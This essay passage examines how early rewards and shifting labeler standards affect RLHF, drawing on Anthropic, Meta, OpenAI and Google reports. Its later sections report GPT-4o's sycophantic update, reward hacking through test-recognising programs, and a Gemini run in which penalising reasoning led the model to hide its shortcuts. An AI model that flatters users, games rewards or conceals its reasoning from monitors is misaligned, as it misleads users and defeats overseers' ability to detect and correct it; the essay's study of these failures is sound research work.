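Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that learners that estimate each action's value make the same updates with such a bonus as they would without it if they started with the potentials as their estimates. The supervisor's idea of progress is therefore a first guess that experience can correct, and it speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good it is.

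A supervisor might also want to change the bonuses as the learner improves. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to potentials that vary over time. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times when the learner arrived in s and s′. The terms still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state has the value it had when the learner arrived.

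Suppose the trainer lowers the first square's potential from 0.5 to 0.2 while the dog is standing on it. If the trainer subtracts the old value when the dog leaves, the total shaping reward stays at zero. Subtracting the new value instead gives the dog a net gain of 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which it could collect again whenever the trainer raised the potential again. A supervisor can therefore adapt its encouragement to the learner's progress without changing the behavior being taught, but only if it subtracts the potential that applied when the learner arrived. Trainers who praise by instinct are unlikely to do this, because they would have to scold the dog as it enters the house.

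### What early rewards leave behind

These proofs concern the best policy, and a real network may not forget its early training so completely. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with image classifiers that had some wrong labels early in training and correct ones later. These classifiers were eventually nearly as accurate on their training images as classifiers that had correct labels throughout, but they were less accurate on new images. Checking only the training images would have missed this lasting effect of the early mistakes.

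The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning without any wrong labels, because the learner's own data change as it improves. To address this, Igl and colleagues periodically copy the current policy into a fresh network. The fresh network learns from the improved policy without going through its earlier stages, and the method raised performance on new levels of two sets of games. Wolf and colleagues, who retrained reward models in rounds, also found that restarting the learner worked best.

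*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that an earlier training setting left a lasting effect on a language model trained directly on people's preferences. The setting, called β, controls how strongly this training holds the model to its original behavior. One group of models trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Although both finished at the same setting, the first group averaged +0.29 on a measure of logic and the second −0.12. There were only five runs of each, and the second group trained for twice as long, so the extra steps might explain the difference. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have tested this.

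Earlier training may also leave residue that doesn't show in a model's current answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) found that how a model's earlier rewards were assigned changed how fast it learned later. Two models with the same test scores could therefore need different amounts of training to learn the same correction. The paper suggests measuring this difference with a short trial run.

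People can also be slow to unlearn. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which people first learned that color didn't matter for a judgment. They then completed hundreds of trials without noticing that color now predicted the right answer every time.

Behavioral psychologists test for a different kind of residue, called resurgence, in three stages:

1. The experimenter rewards one behavior.
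2. The experimenter stops rewarding it and rewards another instead.
3. The experimenter stops all rewards.

In a 1983 study, the psychologist Robert Epstein gave pigeons food for pecking a key, then withheld it until they stopped pecking and rewarded something else, such as turning around. When that reward also stopped, the pigeons went back to pecking. They had therefore retained the earlier behavior, even though they had stopped showing it while the new one was rewarded. Animals tend to try many things when food stops, so a careful experiment should also measure a behavior that was never rewarded. If the old behavior returns more often than that one occurs, general restlessness can't explain the difference.

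None of these network studies included the third stage. The publisher could add it by rewarding one learner for 150-word summaries and then for 100-word ones, while rewarding a second learner for 100 words from the start. Once both wrote 100-word summaries, the publisher would continue training them with rewards only for accuracy. If only the first learner drifted back toward 150 words, its early reward for that length would still be affecting it.

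## Reports from deployed language models

Companies that sell language models have paid labelers who work for weeks or months, up to millions of comparisons, and a learner that changes in response, all of which laboratory studies lack. But these companies train models to improve a product, so they rarely keep a comparison group on the old procedure, and they seldom record what the labelers wanted before training began. Without that record, no one can tell from the labelers' approval of a new model whether it does what they originally wanted.

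### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early detailed account from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers hired online chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and picked the better of two responses at each turn. Anthropic used these choices as the data for RLHF.

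Bai and colleagues first tested how far they could trust a fixed reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a learner against the first model while also scoring it with the second. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, so part of the learner's reward depended on which half of the comparisons had been used to train its reward model. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses, which the early models had seldom written.

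Anthropic's researchers therefore repeated the cycle roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, crowdworkers compared the latest learner's responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the old and new comparisons, then used it to train a new learner. Starting a new learner each time also worked best in Wolf and colleagues' later simulations. Because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, Anthropic showed crowdworkers responses from several versions of the model at once.

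Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained without the weekly updates. But the preferred model had also received about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two learners with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first learner's comparisons were all between responses from the earliest model. The second learner's were split equally among responses from that model, responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second learner. The experiment shows that the choice of responses to compare matters, but some of the gain may have come from the preselected responses, which don't require weekly updates.

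Meta followed a similar schedule for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), labelers made more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches while Meta trained five successive versions of the model. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons on the latest version to keep the reward model accurate.

The third version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Until then, each version had trained only on the best responses of the version before it. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. The decline could have happened even if labelers still valued rhyme, because the second version may have produced too few good rhymes to learn from. A decline from one version to the next is therefore weak evidence that the labelers'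 standards changed.

### Signs of a changing standard

Both companies adapted which responses people judged, but it is less clear whether people used the same criteria throughout. Meta gave its labelers written guidelines. Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so there is no original definition to test the final model against. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, which they say complicates judging the weekly updates.

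Bai and colleagues also report a possible sign that crowdworkers' standards drifted. When crowdworkers compared models that had not yet been through RLHF, their choices showed smaller differences between the models than a similar test had in an earlier project. Bai and colleagues think the main reason was a change in how the models picked their words, but they add that the crowdworkers' expectations may also have changed because they had recently talked mostly to better models. Such a change in expectations would be the comparison effect from the dot experiments, in a real labeling operation. Nobody had the crowdworkers repeat the earlier comparisons, so this explanation remains a guess.

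Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between the earliest model's responses, 70% between preselected responses, and 67% between responses from the weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues infer that better responses are harder to tell apart, and Meta's results support this. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labelers 80.7% of the time when they called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. However, accuracy would also fall if crowdworkers' criteria changed from week to week, so the lower accuracy doesn't show whether they did.

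These labelers would have missed some errors even with a steady standard. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, so the crowdworkers were probably misled, like the evaluators who accepted wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study.

### What developers have disclosed since

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outsiders did not have full access to either project's data and training details. Two documents from 2025 contain less information about labeling than the older papers.

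*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training after the initial training on text. The reward in that training combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI doesn't say how often it collects new labels, whether anyone regrades old responses, or how it keeps labelers to the same criteria.

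The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers this stage of training in one sentence, which lists various tasks, tool use and demonstrations of correct refusals. It doesn't mention labelers. An outsider could not use the two companies' documents to check whether a labeling standard had changed. Either company may re-rate old items without publishing the results, and two companies don't represent the whole industry.

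Such a check might also need to cover supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses rather than preference labels. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, describes this stage as high-leverage for the safety of Google's Gemini models. If the people who write or select the examples slowly became more lenient, an audit of the people comparing responses would miss it.

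### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

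A reward can shift in this way without any rater changing their mind. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs amount to 0.3 and 0.9:

| Weight on primary signal and thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Both signals score the answers exactly as before, but training now favors flattery.

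OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the trial partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

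By Sunday, April 27, the company could see a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to add an optional early testing phase.

The episode looks more like a case of training on a poor proxy for a steady standard than of the standard itself drifting. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI reversed the update within days of seeing the results. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may press thumbs-up when told that a bad plan is brilliant and regret following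 the advice a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

Users' standards could still have drifted. By April 2025, many users had probably used earlier versions of GPT-4o for months and may have come to expect agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't report having people regrade older responses, so its accounts can't rule this out. OpenAI also doesn't say what the primary signal consisted of. If it included fresh human labels, it could have drifted too, although it evidently still discouraged flattery.

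### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A training accident at Google is a clearer case of a learner absorbing the wrong lesson from a correction that never changed. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem.

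The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). As Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes it, the run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common;
- terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

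If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80, a 10% drop that is much smaller than the drop in vocabulary. A developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

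In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty on the reasoning caused the change in wording. As quoted, the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts.

This case shows what a learner can absorb when corrections catch the visible sign of a behavior more reliably than the behavior itself. If the publisher penalized every summary that admitted to guessing a figure, the learner could stop guessing or stop admitting it, and not admitting it is often easier to learn. The penalty did not adapt to the learner's behavior, so the case provides no evidence about drift.

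Anthropic has had similar accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit the habit of hiding their reasoning if their training starts with reasoning from the affected models. The habit could then remain after the developers had corrected the penalty.

### Records that would detect labeler drift

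To find out whether labelers' judgments have drifted, a company could store several hundred pairs of responses before training and periodically mix them into the labelers' work without telling them, like the repeated idea in the Duke study. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch to test its reward models, and labelers could have judged the same pairs again later. A thousand extra judgments would have been less than 0.1% of the total.

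Since noise pushes answers both ways, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose each of the publisher's 1,000 stored pairs contains a 100-word summary and a 150-word one, and a month later the raters reverse 250 choices. If the reversals are noise, about 125 should go each way. If 150 switch to the longer summary and 100 to the shorter one, noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes the reversals are independent, which may not hold when a few people do most of the rating. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. A company with so few raters should also check whether most of them moved in the same direction.

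Every label also needs a date, a code for the person who gave it, the version of the guidelines, and the versions of the model that wrote the responses. Without the codes, a company can't tell whether raters changed their minds or the group's membership changed, as it did at Anthropic. It could also mistake a deliberate policy change for drift if it doesn't record the guideline versions.

Finally, current raters should grade old outputs alongside new recruits who have the original instructions and haven't seen the learner's recent work. Comparing both groups with the original grades narrows down the cause:

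| Experienced raters | New recruits | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original grades | Same | The standard held |
| Different | Same | Experience with the task or the learner's outputs changed the raters |
| Different | Different, in the same direction | Something outside the loop changed, such as public taste |
| Same | Different | The recruits differ from the original raters |

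For the second row, adding a third group that graded a fixed mixture of responses would help separate the effect of the learner's outputs from the effect of practice.

Outsiders could already try part of this, because Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons in 2022. New raters could judge the same pairs under the original instructions. Their answers would show whether people now choose differently, but not whether the original crowdworkers changed during those five weeks.
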